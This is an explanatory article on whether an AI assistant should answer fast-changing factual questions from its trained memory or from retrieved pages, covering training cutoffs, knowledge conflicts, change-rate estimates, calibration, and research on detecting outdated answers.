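# When an AI Assistant Should Trust Retrieved Text over Its Own Memory on Fast-Changing Facts

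## The model's memory, retrieved text and conflicts between them

A large language model is a program that takes in text and predicts what text comes next. AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, which can answer a factual question from what they retained in training or with web pages from a search tool added to the question. The choice matters for officeholders, prices, rules and team rosters, which can change after training stops, but hardly matters for stable facts such as the boiling point of water.

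Take the question of which team the baseball player Juan Soto plays for. Wallat, Nejdl and Sikdar (2026), in *When Facts Change*, use it to introduce an experiment on documents that contradict a model's memory. In their illustration the model's training data stops at the end of 2024, and from the question alone the model produces "San Diego Padres". Soto joined the New York Mets in 2025. Once a page reporting the move sits in the input, the same model can answer "New York Mets". (The stored answer was stale even before training ended, since Soto spent the 2024 season with the New York Yankees.)

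### Answering from memory

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far. The software running the model picks one token, adds it to the end and repeats. The probability of a whole answer *a* to a question *q* is therefore a product over its tokens:

P(a | q; θ) = P(a₁ | q; θ) × P(a₂ | q, a₁; θ) × …

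Here θ stands for the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Training runs the model over a large amount of text and repeatedly makes small changes to the weights to raise the probability of the token that came next. If many of those texts list Soto as a Padres player, the trained model gives "Padres" a high probability after a question about his team. Parametric memory, or "memory" for short, is the information a model can produce from its weights alone. The answer it gives with no document and no search is its closed-book answer.

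Anthropic (2026), the company behind Claude, tested its models' memory by asking them factual questions on 41 subjects without letting them look anything up. It marked each answer right, wrong or declined. Claude Sonnet 5.5 got more questions right than its predecessor, Sonnet 5, but also slightly more wrong, which means it declined less often.

A model's weights contain no dated records of facts. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2025) describes an experiment in which Augenstein's group removed most of the neurons from layers where earlier researchers had assumed the knowledge was stored. The model's predictions barely changed. The group suspects that much of the knowledge is in the attention weights, which relate tokens to one another. If researchers can't confidently locate a fact in the weights, they can hardly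 determine its age by inspecting them.

### The training cutoff

The training cutoff is the date after which little or nothing entered the model's training data. Developers usually publish it as a single month, which leaves out a lot of detail.

Coverage thins out before the end. People go on writing about an event for months and years, so when a developer stops collecting text, the latest events have had the least written about them. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), a page of specifications, accordingly lists two dates: a training data cutoff, and a "reliable knowledge cutoff" up to which the model's knowledge is "most extensive and reliable". For Fable 5.1 both fall in June 2026. For the older and smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 they are five months apart. Its reliable cutoff is February 2025, but its training data ran to July 2025, according to Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training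 data?*

Coverage also varies by subject. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* gives a cutoff of March 2026 but warns that the model's knowledge in some domains may stop at January 2025, fourteen months earlier. Someone asking that model about Soto can't tell which date applies to baseball.

Part of the unevenness may come from how developers build models. Shankar (2026), in *Exploring Claude/GPT Knowledge Cutoffs & Pre-training Timelines*, describes training on a scrape of the internet, then on "textbook quality" material, and then a last stage that turns the result into an assistant. These stages need not use text of the same age. In a disclosure about Gemini 3 Pro's training data, Google (2026) gives a cutoff of January 2025 and adds that it may update its models after that date. Training data can also include text that other models generated, as Anthropic's does, and that text can repeat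 facts from an older model.

Models can also answer some questions about facts that changed after their training cutoff. Wallat and colleagues asked models closed-book questions about facts that changed in 2025, and nearly all of the models had cutoffs before that year. The best model, GPT-OSS-120B, got 11.5 per cent right, compared with 57.0 per cent on facts that do not change. They suggest this is probably because the training data included announcements of upcoming changes and the models sometimes guessed correctly.

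Anthropic's *Models overview* gives a cutoff of June 2026 for all four of its current models: Claude Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives 30 April 2026 for a model released on 3 September, so its knowledge was four months old at release. Many developers publish no cutoff. In *How stale is your AI?*, Jozefiak (2026) checked 20 models from eight companies in September 2026 and found a published cutoff for ten. Asking the model is a poor substitute because most of its training text was written before the model existed and doesn't describe it. Shankar scores models on questions about dates and infers the training timeline from their answers, but presents all the results as estimates.

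### How a search tool adds pages to the input

When a user asks a question, the software of an assistant with a search tool gives the model the question and a description of the available tools. The model then generates either an answer or text requesting a search, with a query such as "Juan Soto team 2025". Software outside the model runs the query against an index of the web, selects the pages or passages that match best, and adds them to the model's input. The model then generates an answer from the longer input. Researchers call this general arrangement retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. In simpler versions, the software searches for every question without a request from the model.

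Adding retrieved text *d* changes what the model computes from P(a | q; θ) to P(a | q, d; θ), but the weights θ, which hold its memory, stay the same. A page about the Mets raises the probability of "Mets" by an amount that depends on both the page and how strongly the weights favour "Padres".

A retrieved page does not change the model's memory and affects answers only while it remains in the input. Jozefiak writes of a model whose training data ends in April, "Open a new chat and it is April again."

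Retrieved text usually fits in a model's input. Claude Fable 5.1 accepts a million tokens, or roughly 555,000 words, according to Anthropic. Getting a model to use the text is harder, and Augenstein reports that models follow long inputs less faithfully than short ones.

### Three kinds of conflict

Sources of knowledge can disagree in more than one way. A survey by Xu and colleagues (2024), which *MillStone* (2025) summarises, divides the disagreements into three kinds:

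- Memory against context: the weights favour the Padres, and a retrieved page puts Soto on the Mets.
- Document against document: a season preview from 2023 has Soto on the Padres, and a news report from 2025 has him on the Mets.
- Inconsistency within memory: with no document supplied, "Which team does Soto play for?" brings out the Padres, and "Name Soto's current club" brings out the Yankees.

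The technical names are context-memory, inter-context and intra-memory conflict. "Knowledge conflict" with no further label usually means a clash between memory and retrieved text.

Updated information is a common cause of conflict between the model's memory and retrieved text, and *Conflicts in Texts* (2025) points to it. A fact changes after training and a page records the change, but the model's weights stay the same. A page can also be wrong, or older than the training data, so a disagreement alone does not show which one is wrong.

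*Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) lists three causes of disagreement between documents, which are irrelevant noise, outdated pages and deliberate misinformation. Outdated pages matter most for changing facts, because both documents may have been true when they were written. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) includes temporal conflicts as one of six types in a set of 5,781 test samples. All seven models tested fell short at resolving the conflicts, and they favoured evidence that came earlier in the input. According to *MillStone*, Su and colleagues (2024) found that larger models favour later evidence. The two studies used different models and datasets, and the direction of the bias remains unsettled. Either bias is a problem for changing facts, because a page's position in the input doesn't reliably indicate its age.

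Many assistants keep notes about a user from one conversation to the next, and their makers also call these notes memory. Software pastes the notes into the input like any other text, so they are not part of parametric memory. A clash between a saved note and another supplied text is therefore a conflict between two documents. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* classifies the conflicts it studies, between an agent's saved memory and its stored instructions for doing tasks, the same way.

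Inconsistency within memory goes back mainly to training data that contradicts itself, according to *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026). Changing facts supply such contradictions in bulk, because text from before and after a change goes into the same training run. One way to find them is to reword a question and see whether the answer moves. Another, which Augenstein's group uses, is semantic entropy. The researcher draws many answers to one question, groups those that mean the same thing, and computes

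H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of answers in group i. Ten answers that all name the Padres give an entropy of 0. Five for the Padres and five for the Yankees give 1 bit. A low figure shows only that the memory is consistent: a model that never met the news about the Mets could name the Padres ten times out of ten.

### Four questions that run together

Deciding whether to trust the model or the page in the Soto case involves at least four separate problems, and an assistant can get one right and another wrong.

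1. *Is the stored answer still true?* This concerns the world since the cutoff. It turns on how much time has passed and on how liable the fact is to change, which researchers call its mutability. A player's team is mutable. Soto's birthplace, Santo Domingo, is not.

2. *Is a search worth making?* A search costs time and money and may bring back bad pages. An answer that is probably still true can deserve a check if a mistake would be expensive, and one that is probably out of date may not if nothing hangs on it.

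3. *Which source is more likely right?* This arises only once the text has arrived, and the correct answer may be "neither". Wallat and colleagues include the case of a false page that puts Soto on the Chicago White Sox. The stored answer is out of date and the page is wrong. Knowing that players change teams gives no reason to reject the page, so the model needs other cues, such as the page's date, its publisher or a second report.

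4. *Which source did the model use?* This concerns the history of one particular answer, its provenance. A model with a cutoff of June 2026 may well have "Mets" in its weights, produce the answer from there and cite a page that happens to agree. Tracing an answer to its origin is hard. Augenstein notes that the methods for doing so are expensive, need full access to the weights and can yield contradictory findings when researchers apply them to only part of the network.

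A test that scores only the final answer cannot show why the model gave it. The model might answer "New York Mets" because it judged a retrieved page correctly, because it tends to copy whatever the input contains, or because its memory is more recent than the tester assumed.

### Calibration and AUROC

Experiments on these questions often evaluate a score attached to an answer, such as the model's confidence in it. Two properties of this score matter and are easy to confuse.

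Calibration is the match between confidence and the actual rate of being right. The confidence may be a figure that the model states in words or one that a researcher computes from its token probabilities. Suppose a model attaches 80 per cent confidence to each of 100 answers. If about 80 are right, it is well calibrated at that level; if 60 are right, it is overconfident by 20 points. Perfect calibration means that, for every confidence level c,

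P(correct | confidence = c) = c.

AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", measures how well a score separates two groups of cases. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 means random guessing and 1 means perfect separation. For example, suppose a detector scores five stored answers for how likely each is to be out of date. The two outdated answers score 0.9 and 0.4, and the three current ones score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. There are six ways to pair an outdated answer with a current one. The outdated answer at 0.9 scores above all three current ones and the one at 0.4 scores above two, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

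A score can be well calibrated but have a poor AUROC, or the reverse. A model that is 70 per cent confident in every answer and right 70 per cent of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5 because its confidence does not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Halving all five of the detector's scores would change every probability it reports but not their order, so its AUROC would stay at 0.83. AUROC is therefore the better guide to which stored answers to check first. A rule such as "search whenever the chance of being out of date exceeds 20 per cent" also needs calibrated probabilities, because it compares them with a fixed threshold.

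## How quickly facts change and how likely a stored answer is out of date

To apply a search threshold, an assistant needs to estimate the chance that its stored answer is out of date. A simple formula calculates this chance from how often the fact changes and how much time has passed since the model's training cutoff, though both are harder to obtain than they seem.

### Mutability and drift

*MuLan* (Fierro, Garneau and colleagues, 2024) treats mutability, or whether a fact can change, as a property of a type of fact. It sorts 35 types from Wikidata, a public database, into mutable facts, immutable facts and facts with several right answers at once, such as the countries that border France. A footballer's club is mutable. For example, the goalkeeper Gianluigi Buffon played for Paris Saint-Germain in 2018 but not in 2023. In training data without dates, sentences about France's neighbours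 look much like sentences about Buffon's successive clubs. Even so, a simple classifier applied to the internal states of six models could usually tell mutable facts from immutable ones, but this does not show whether the models use the difference.

Drift is a change that has actually happened. Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, compare the true answer on two dates, the model's cutoff and the present:

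drifted = (true answer at the cutoff ≠ true answer now)

Josh Shapiro succeeded Tom Wolf as governor of Pennsylvania in January 2023. When Elbadry and colleagues took their copy of Wikidata in April 2026, the fact of who held that office had drifted for Llama 2, which has a cutoff of September 2022, but not for Gemma 2, which has a cutoff of June 2024. The office is equally mutable in both cases. The definition of drift compares a fact only at the model's cutoff and at the date of the Wikidata copy, so a coach who leaves a club and returns between those dates produces no drift.

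### Why a year without change proves little

Researchers who study changing facts also need stable ones for comparison, and a year of observation is too short to identify them reliably. Suppose a set has 500 permanent facts and 500 that change once every five years on average. By the formula derived below, about 409 of the mutable facts will not change during the year. If researchers classify every unchanged fact as stable, that group will contain 909 facts, and 45 per cent of them will be mutable. After 25 years, only about three of the 500 mutable facts would still be in the group.

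The annotators who marked questions as "evergreen" or not for *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?* (2025) used a similarly long window, generally treating a fact as established if it had stood for 20 to 30 years. They had to allow for exceptions such as the largest known star, a record that new discoveries recently changed.

Phan and Nguyen (2026) point out in *ViAdminShift*, a benchmark built on an administrative reform in Vietnam, that an earlier benchmark compares facts that changed with facts that could have changed but did not. That comparison can show how a model copes when facts change, but not whether it recognises which facts can change, because the facts in both groups can.

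*Not All Memories Age the Same* (Karhade, 2026) applies survival analysis, the statistics of how long things last, to stored facts. If a coach is still in the job after four years, the tenure is recorded as "at least four years", not as permanent. This is the standard treatment for cases that have not yet changed, which statisticians call right-censored observations.

A database's edit history can also be a poor guide to how often facts change. Volunteers often create Wikidata entries in one concerted effort and then leave them alone for months or years, according to *How Stable is Knowledge Base Knowledge?* (2022). An unedited entry may be out of date, and an edit may correct an old mistake rather than record a change in the world.

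### Twelve classes, from an hour to never

A yes-or-no label for whether a fact changes puts a share price and a head of state in the same group. *Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts* (2023) instead sorts facts into 13 classes by how long they stay true, from seconds to centuries. In *How often do Answers Change?*, Piryani, Mert and Jatowt (2026) classify questions rather than facts. Their dataset, RecencyQA, groups 4,031 questions by the expected time until the answer changes: an hour, a few hours, a day, a few days, a week, a few weeks, a month, a few months, a year, a few years, many years, or never. A question about who is president of the United States would fall under "a few years", and one about the chemical symbol for gold under "never".

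A second label records whether a question's class stays the same over time. "When is the World Technology Summit held?" is stationary because it gets a new answer every year. "Who is leading the Olympic medal table?" is non-stationary because the leader can change within hours during the Games, while the answer does not change between Games. The wording is identical in both periods, so the question alone is not enough to assign a single class. RecencyQA has 2,910 stationary questions and 1,121 non-stationary ones.

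Language models produced most of these labels. The researchers had Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta, classify each question 13 times, and took the most frequent class. With 12 classes, 13 draws guarantee only that some class comes up at least twice, so ties are possible, although the researchers claim there will always be a strict majority. Three other models voted on stationarity. If Llama's 13 answers varied, the researchers marked the question non-stationary whatever the vote. If the 13 agreed but the vote was for non-stationary, they discarded the question. Some questions may therefore be labelled "non-stationary" only because Llama's answers varied between "a year" and "a few years".

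Six graduate students checked a sample of 240 questions, each with a short description of the circumstances. Their majority label matched the dataset's recency class in 76 per cent of cases and its stationarity label in 78 per cent. Counting a neighbouring class as a match raised the recency figure only to 81 per cent. Scores against these labels are therefore approximate.

The study then tested six open models of 7 to 72 billion parameters, all older and smaller than the leading assistants of late 2026. Google's Gemma 3 (27 billion parameters), given a few worked examples in its prompt, picked the correct class most often, at 52 per cent of the time. It came within one class 79 per cent of the time.

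Gemma did much worse when the circumstances changed. Piryani and colleagues gave it each non-stationary question twice, with descriptions that called for different classes, such as a medal table question set during the Games and then between them. It was right 47 per cent of the time with one description and 45 per cent with the other, but it was right with both on only 15 per cent of questions, compared with about 21 per cent if the two successes were independent. Gemma seems to settle on a class for the question and adjust it too little when the description changes.

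### The constant-rate estimate

Suppose a fact changes at a steady rate of r times a year, so that in any short slice of time the chance of a change is r multiplied by the length of the slice. Divide the t years since the cutoff into n equal slices. The stored answer survives one slice with probability 1 − rt/n, and all of them with probability (1 − rt/n)ⁿ. As the slices get shorter, that expression approaches exp(−rt). The chance of at least one change is what remains:

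P(changed) = 1 − exp(−r × t)

Elbadry and colleagues use this formula as a baseline for their own detector. They estimate r by dividing the number of changes before the cutoff by the number of years on record. *Change Detection and Notification of Webpages* (2019) surveys decades of web search work that used the same steady-rate model to estimate how often pages change, since a search engine's saved copy of a page goes stale when the page changes.

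Suppose a football club has changed coach 6 times in 12 years, and a user asks for the coach's name 1.5 years after the cutoff. The rate r is 6/12 = 0.5 changes a year, so rt = 0.75 and P = 1 − exp(−0.75) = 0.53, which means the stored name is slightly more likely than not to be out of date. For an office that changes hands every five years on average, r = 0.2, so over the same 1.5 years rt = 0.3 and P = 0.26.

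| Fact | Rate per year | After 6 months | After 1.5 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office that changes every 5 years | 0.2 | 10% | 26% | 45% |
| Club with 6 coaching changes in 12 years | 0.5 | 22% | 53% | 78% |
| Fee revised about once a year | 1.0 | 39% | 78% | 95% |

The product rt, 0.75 for the club, is the expected number of changes. It is larger than the probability of a change because some clubs will change coach more than once in the period. Solving the formula for t gives the time at which a stored answer reaches a chosen risk of being out of date. The risk reaches 20 per cent after 0.223/r years, which is a little over five months for the club and about thirteen for the office.

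The 53 per cent figure is imprecise because it is based on only six events, and a count of six has a typical random error of about √6, or 2.4. Rates of 0.3 and 0.7 are both plausible for this club, and they would give 36 and 65 per cent.

When a fact has no record of past changes to count, a recency class can be used to estimate how often it changes. If "a few years" means three, the rate is one-third a year, and the risk that an answer is out of date after 1.5 years is 39 per cent. If "many years" means ten, the risk is 14 per cent. The two classes are adjacent, so a model whose label is "within one class" of the right one can still put the risk on the wrong side of a 20 per cent threshold.

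In Karhade's tests of retrieval from stored records, discounting all facts by age at the same rate did 18 times worse than ignoring age. A five-year-old genetic test result may still be current when yesterday's blood pressure reading is out of date.

### Where the formula breaks down

The formula can be far off for elected offices, because elections come on schedule. Suppose an office has fixed four-year terms and changes hands every five years on average. If the cutoff falls a month before a handover and the question comes a month after it, the formula gives a 3 per cent chance that the stored answer is out of date, but the true figure is close to 100 per cent if the outgoing holder had reached a term limit. If the cutoff falls just after a handover and the question comes three years later, the formula gives 45 per cent, even though only a death, a resignation or a removal could have changed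 the answer.

The Olympic medal table is a more extreme case. Suppose the lead changes six times at each Summer Games, which averages 1.5 changes a year. The formula gives a 31 per cent chance of a change in any three-month gap, but the real chance is near zero if the gap contains no Games and near certainty if it contains one. When a fact changes only during scheduled events, their dates predict a change better than an average rate does.

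A value's age can affect how likely it is to change, even when changes follow no schedule. Karhade fitted a Weibull distribution, a more flexible curve in which the chance that a value lasts longer than t is exp(−(t/τ)^κ), where τ sets the time scale and κ the shape. With κ = 1, this is the constant-rate formula. As a value ages, it becomes more likely to change if κ is above 1 and less likely if κ is below 1. In data from 107 Wikipedia articles, κ was below 1 for every group of facts. In 1,163 simulated patient records, it was below 1 for nine of ten groups, all except chemotherapy drugs.

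The effect can be large. With illustrative values of τ = 2 years and κ = 0.5, a newly set value has a 58 per cent chance of changing within 1.5 years, and one that has already stood for ten years has a 15 per cent chance. The constant-rate formula gives 53 per cent for both. However, part of Karhade's result may come from grouping fast-changing and slow-changing facts together. Such a group will show this pattern even if each fact changes at its own constant rate, because the values that last longest mostly belong to the slow-changing facts. Either way, a long-standing answer in a mixed group deserves more trust than a recent one.

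The formula also gives zero risk to any fact with no recorded change, since r = 0 makes P = 0 however much time passes. This affected 8 per cent of the queries that Elbadry and colleagues examined, and the formula could not rank them. The usual remedy is to include data from similar facts when estimating the rate. Suppose a club has kept its only coach for four years, and comparable clubs change coach 0.5 times a year. Counting the comparable clubs' rate as two extra years with one change gives a rate of (0 + 1)/(4 + 2) = 0.17, and a risk of 22 per cent after 1.5 years. Karhade's method does something similar, starting a new case from the values for its group and giving the case's own history more weight as data accumulate.

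### One reform, thousands of changes

Past rates of change are least useful when a single decision changes many facts together. On 1 July 2025 Vietnam cut its 63 provinces to 34, abolished all 696 districts and replaced its 10,035 wards, the smallest units, with 3,321. Only 127 wards kept their name, type and boundaries. If each ward independently had a 1 per cent chance of changing each year, about 100 would change in a typical year, and the chance of nearly all changing at once would be negligible. After such an event, many of a model's stored answers become wrong together, so one page about the reform is reason to doubt thousands of them. The National Assembly had passed the provincial resolution on 12 June, so the date of the change was public for nearly three weeks beforehand, even though no one could have predicted it from the past rate.

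Phan and Nguyen turned the reform into 7,995 test questions, released in November 2026. Units that went through the reform unchanged serve as a control group, because the old answers about them are still right. Seven small models whose memory did not include the reform correctly answered 73 to 91 per cent of questions where neither ward nor province had changed, and at most 1 per cent where both had.

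More surprisingly, models trained late enough for their data to cover the reform often failed to apply it. Of 67 models, 20 could give the new province for at least half of the affected wards when the question mentioned the reorganisation. When the question only quoted an old address, 14 of those 20 gave the new province alone at most 11 per cent of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 did so about half the time. An old address arguably invites an old answer, so Phan and Nguyen also asked about wards by their post-reform names. Opus 5.5 then usually put the new province first, but DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash still gave the old one for 82 per cent of the names that had also existed before the reform.

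The constant-rate formula leaves out this kind of error because it counts only changes after the cutoff, on the assumption that the model will give the answer that was true on that date. For a model trained after July 2025, the reform adds nothing to the estimated risk, even though the model may still answer from the old map.

### Elapsed time and the current year

Both the start and the end of the interval t can be wrong. The published cutoff, which sets the start, may be too late for a given subject. Adding Gemini 3.7 Flash's possible gap of fourteen months to the club's 1.5 years raises the risk from 53 to 74 per cent.

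At the other end is today's date, which a model cannot get from its weights. van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, a Stanford study from August 2026, measured what year models work with by default. They used two tasks:

- The associative task looks at verb tense. The researchers gave a model the opening "In 1960 there" and compared the probabilities of "was" and "were" with those of "is", "are" and "will". They repeated this for other years, and took the first year in which the past tense became less likely than the present and future as the model's current year.
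- The declarative task asks for the current year outright, in ten different wordings, and averages the replies.

Across 13 models not yet trained as assistants, the verb-tense year fell within 0.85 years of the training cutoff on average. The stated year was erratic at that stage. For the small open model OLMo 2 1B, it averaged 2011, with a spread of 15 years between wordings. After that model was trained on example conversations, every reply was 2023, the year its training data ended. If a model treats its cutoff year as the present, t is close to zero, and so is the estimated risk, whatever the rate of change.

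The researchers tried three ways of moving both years to a chosen target, mostly on versions of OLMo 2 1B:

- *Stating the year in the prompt.* With a model trained to expect such a statement, the stated year matched the target in 94.6 per cent of 351 trials, and the verb-tense year in 1.7 per cent. Told that the year was 2223, the model repeated 2223, but its verb tenses still put the present at 2023.
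- *Fine-tuning on text with every year shifted.* The stated year followed the shift closely. The verb-tense year hit the target in one of eight models.
- *Editing the weights directly.* An edit aimed at the stated year moved only the stated year. An edit aimed at verb tense brought the verb-tense year within six years of all eight targets, and the model went on stating 2022 or 2023.

Newer and larger models did somewhat better with a prompt. The best, Qwen3.5-27B, stated the right year every time and used a verb tense that matched it for 53 per cent of targets. Verb tense is an indirect measure, since a model could use "was" for the wrong years and still subtract dates correctly. Software can calculate t without the model by subtracting the published cutoff from the date on a clock.

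Giving a model the correct date does not guarantee a current answer, though. Phan and Nguyen put today's date in the system prompt, the instructions placed before a conversation, and asked about 80 old addresses, once each. With step-by-step reasoning switched off, 10 of 12 models gave only the old province in 68 to 100 per cent of their answers. The date worked better inside the question. When the question opened with "as of" and the current month, and the models reasoned before answering, seven of eight never gave the old province alone.

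## Why a confident answer can still be out of date

The football club in the rate calculation changed coach 6 times in 12 years. Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated on the day of its cutoff and names the club's coach with 95 per cent confidence. When a user asks 1.5 years later, there is a 47 per cent chance that the club has not changed coach. The answer is right only if the name was correct at the cutoff and the coach has stayed, which has a probability of 0.95 × 0.47, or about 45 per cent. The model's confidence is still 95 per cent because its weights have not changed.

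If a fact changes on average r times a year, an answer given with calibrated confidence c at the training cutoff has an accuracy of about c × exp(−rt) after t years. For a permanent fact, r is zero and the confidence stays calibrated, so a test made up of stable questions can't reveal this decline in accuracy.

A mixed test can also hide most of this overconfidence. If 80 of 100 questions concern permanent facts and 20 concern clubs like this one, a model that is 95 per cent confident on all of them will be right about 85 per cent of the time. A tester would see ten points of overconfidence, but the model is overconfident by 50 points on the club questions and well calibrated on the rest. Lowering every confidence by ten points would fix the average but leave both groups miscalibrated.

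### What studies of confidence measure

Kadavath and colleagues (2022), as summarised in *Not One Belief* (2026), asked models whether their own proposed answers were true and measured the probability they gave to the word "True". For large models, this probability was fairly well calibrated on many tasks. Later studies often found that models were overconfident when they stated their confidence in words, and *Position* (2026) notes that reinforcement learning can make calibration worse. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found no clear difference between models' confidence in their right answers and in their wrong ones. In one group of wrong answers, confidence was close to zero when the answer came from the user but as high as 60 per cent when it was the model's own.

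Some recent studies leave out changing facts. *Shared Doubt* (2026) filters out questions such as who runs Apple, because the reference answers may no longer hold. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) tests factual claims, but not those whose truth changes over time. Excluding these facts is sensible, since current answers would be marked wrong against an old answer key, but the resulting calibration figures apply only to stable facts.

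A model's stated confidence also depends on how famous the subject is. In *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026), models tended to rate their confidence at 5 for famous subjects and 3 for obscure ones. GPT-4o's ratings correlated more with a subject's fame (0.31) than with whether the model had known the particular fact (0.21). Fame is a poor guide to whether a fact is current, because a famous club can sack its coach as easily as an obscure one.

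A model's uncertainty is only weakly related to whether an answer can change. *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?* used 200 questions with permanent answers and 200 with changeable ones, and computed two measures of uncertainty from the token probabilities of 11 models. The correlations between these measures and whether the answer could change ranged from 0.17 to 0.35. Asking a model whether the answer can change worked better. Llama 3.1, with 70 billion parameters, scored 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect and random labels get 0.64. A model may therefore classify a question as changeable and still answer it with high confidence.

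### Misjudging where knowledge ends

A model that could identify where its knowledge ends could at least lower its confidence about later periods. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, tested for this ability using 2,226 dated facts about the US economy, such as the inflation rate in June 2023. For most facts, they first asked the model to pick the right value from four candidates. They then offered each value twice, once with "I know this value" and once with "I do not know this value", and compared the two sets of answers quarter by quarter.

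Llama 3.3's accuracy fell to chance after the second quarter of 2021, although its published cutoff is December 2023. It kept choosing "I know" at more than half its earlier rate until the first quarter of 2023, seven quarters later. GPT-5's accuracy and its rate of "I know" answers both dropped off in the third quarter of 2024, in line with its published cutoff.

Before that date, GPT-5 chose "I know" too rarely. It picked the right value for 76 per cent of facts but chose "I know" for only 38 per cent, and it was right on 61 per cent of those it disclaimed knowing. The 76 and 38 per cent are not strictly comparable, because the first leaves out 886 facts that a model could get right by repeating the previous month's value, while the second covers all 2,226. Picking the right value from four options is also easier than producing it.

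Inflation in June 2023 is a fixed historical fact, so the study tests whether models can identify where their knowledge ends, not whether they can identify an outdated answer. Llama's error would still matter for changing facts. Its knowledge of these figures ended ten quarters before its published cutoff. If its knowledge of football ended equally early, t for the club would be 4 years instead of 1.5, and the chance that the 95 per cent answer is right would fall from 45 to 13 per cent.

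### Five answer states

An answer about a changing fact can go wrong in several ways. Elbadry and colleagues sort answers into five states, with examples from Llama 2, which has a cutoff of September 2022.

| State | Changed since the cutoff? | Question | Llama 2's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable-correct | No | Who chaired the Bank of England in 2014? | Carney | Carney |
| Anachronism | No | Who owned Dynabook in 2020? | Toshiba | Sharp |
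| Stale-recall | Yes | Who coaches Paris Saint-Germain in 2026? | Tuchel | Luis Enrique |
| Obsolete-current | Yes | Who governs Pennsylvania in 2024? | Wolf | Shapiro |
| Confabulation | Yes | Who coaches NK Lokomotiva in 2026? | Bilić | Jelavić |

An obsolete-current answer was right at the cutoff, and it is the only kind of error the thought experiment adds to those the model was already making. A stale-recall answer was already wrong at the cutoff. For example, an answer naming Thomas Tuchel as coach of Paris Saint-Germain was out of date by Llama 2's cutoff because he had left in December 2020, and the club has changed coach again since that cutoff. A confabulated answer matches nobody on record, which usually suggests that the model made up the name, but can also happen because Wikidata has a gap or spells the name differently.

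Among Llama 2's 3,511 answers, the researchers counted 165 obsolete-current cases, 190 stale-recall cases and 864 confabulations. The largest group, with 1,611 answers, falls outside the five states and consists of other wrong answers about facts that had not changed. This group was even larger for each of the other five models. All six models are small and did not know most of the facts. A larger model would probably give more outdated answers and fewer confabulations.

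### A probe that reads hidden states

Elbadry and colleagues then asked whether a model's internal computation contains any sign that a fact has changed. Their 3,511 questions cover 1,342 facts about who headed a government, coached a team, chaired an organisation or owned a company from 2010 to 2026. The six models have between 2 and 9 billion parameters and training cutoffs from September 2022 to June 2024.

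At each layer of a model, every token has a hidden state, a list of thousands of numbers that the next layer takes as its input. A linear probe is a weighted sum of these numbers:

drift score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

The h values come from the model's hidden state at the first meaningful token of its answer. Training leaves the model unchanged and adjusts only the weights w and the constant b, until the score tends to be positive for facts that changed after the cutoff and negative for the rest. The researchers trained the probe on 80 per cent of the facts and tested it on the other 20 per cent. They kept all questions about one fact in the same group, because otherwise the probe could have memorised which facts had changed.

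A probe could do well by using only the year in the question, because a question about 2014 cannot involve a change after a 2022 cutoff, while a question about 2026 often does. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.94 to 0.98 on questions about all years, but only 0.80 to 0.93 when the researchers trained and tested it on years after each model's cutoff year. This restriction makes the year less useful to the probe, but the year still helps because a change is more likely by 2026 than by 2023. However, removing words about time from the questions lowered the average AUROC by only 0.04.

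On the same post-cutoff questions, 11 methods based on confidence, correctness or consistency had average AUROCs of 0.49 to 0.56, which is close to guessing. They included token entropy, semantic entropy and earlier probes for truthfulness. The comparison was uneven because only the drift probe was trained on examples of drift, but the researchers present it as a test of whether confidence carries the same information as that probe. The stale-recall answers suggest that it doesn't. A filter that flagged answers above the 80th percentile of entropy missed 55 per cent of the stale-recall answers, and 31 per cent of them had lower entropy than the median correct answer. Semantic entropy fails because the model gives the same outdated name each time.

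The directions of the probes' weights also support this. If two probes used the same information, their weights would point in similar directions, with a cosine near 1. The absolute cosine between the drift probe and the probes for correctness and uncertainty was at most 0.09, so their directions were almost perpendicular. Removing the correctness and uncertainty directions from the hidden states changed the drift AUROC by at most 0.002.

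### How a model could register a change it never saw

Llama 2's cutoff came four months before Josh Shapiro took office, so it is odd that its hidden states could indicate that the governorship had changed. Several ordinary explanations can all be partly true.

The hidden state may reflect how often a post changes hands. The constant-rate formula, which needs no access to the model, reached an AUROC of 0.71 on facts that had changed at least once before the cutoff. That is higher than every confidence method, but the probe reached 0.91 on the same questions, so past rates of change explain only part of the probe's success.

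Text written before a change can also show that it is coming. By September 2022, Shapiro was already his party's nominee, and Tom Wolf could not run for a third consecutive term. A model trained on that news may well associate Wolf with leaving office soon.

The training data may also include some text from after the published cutoff. *LLMLagBench* (2025) found several models with more than one partial cutoff, possibly caused by separate stages of training.

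The probe works best on facts that training text often links to dates. Elbadry and colleagues counted how often each fact's officeholders appeared near a year or a word such as "former" in Dolma, a public collection of training text. The probe's AUROC was 0.95 for the quarter of facts with the most such mentions and 0.78 for the quarter with the fewest. Dolma is a stand-in for the models' real training data, which the researchers could not search.

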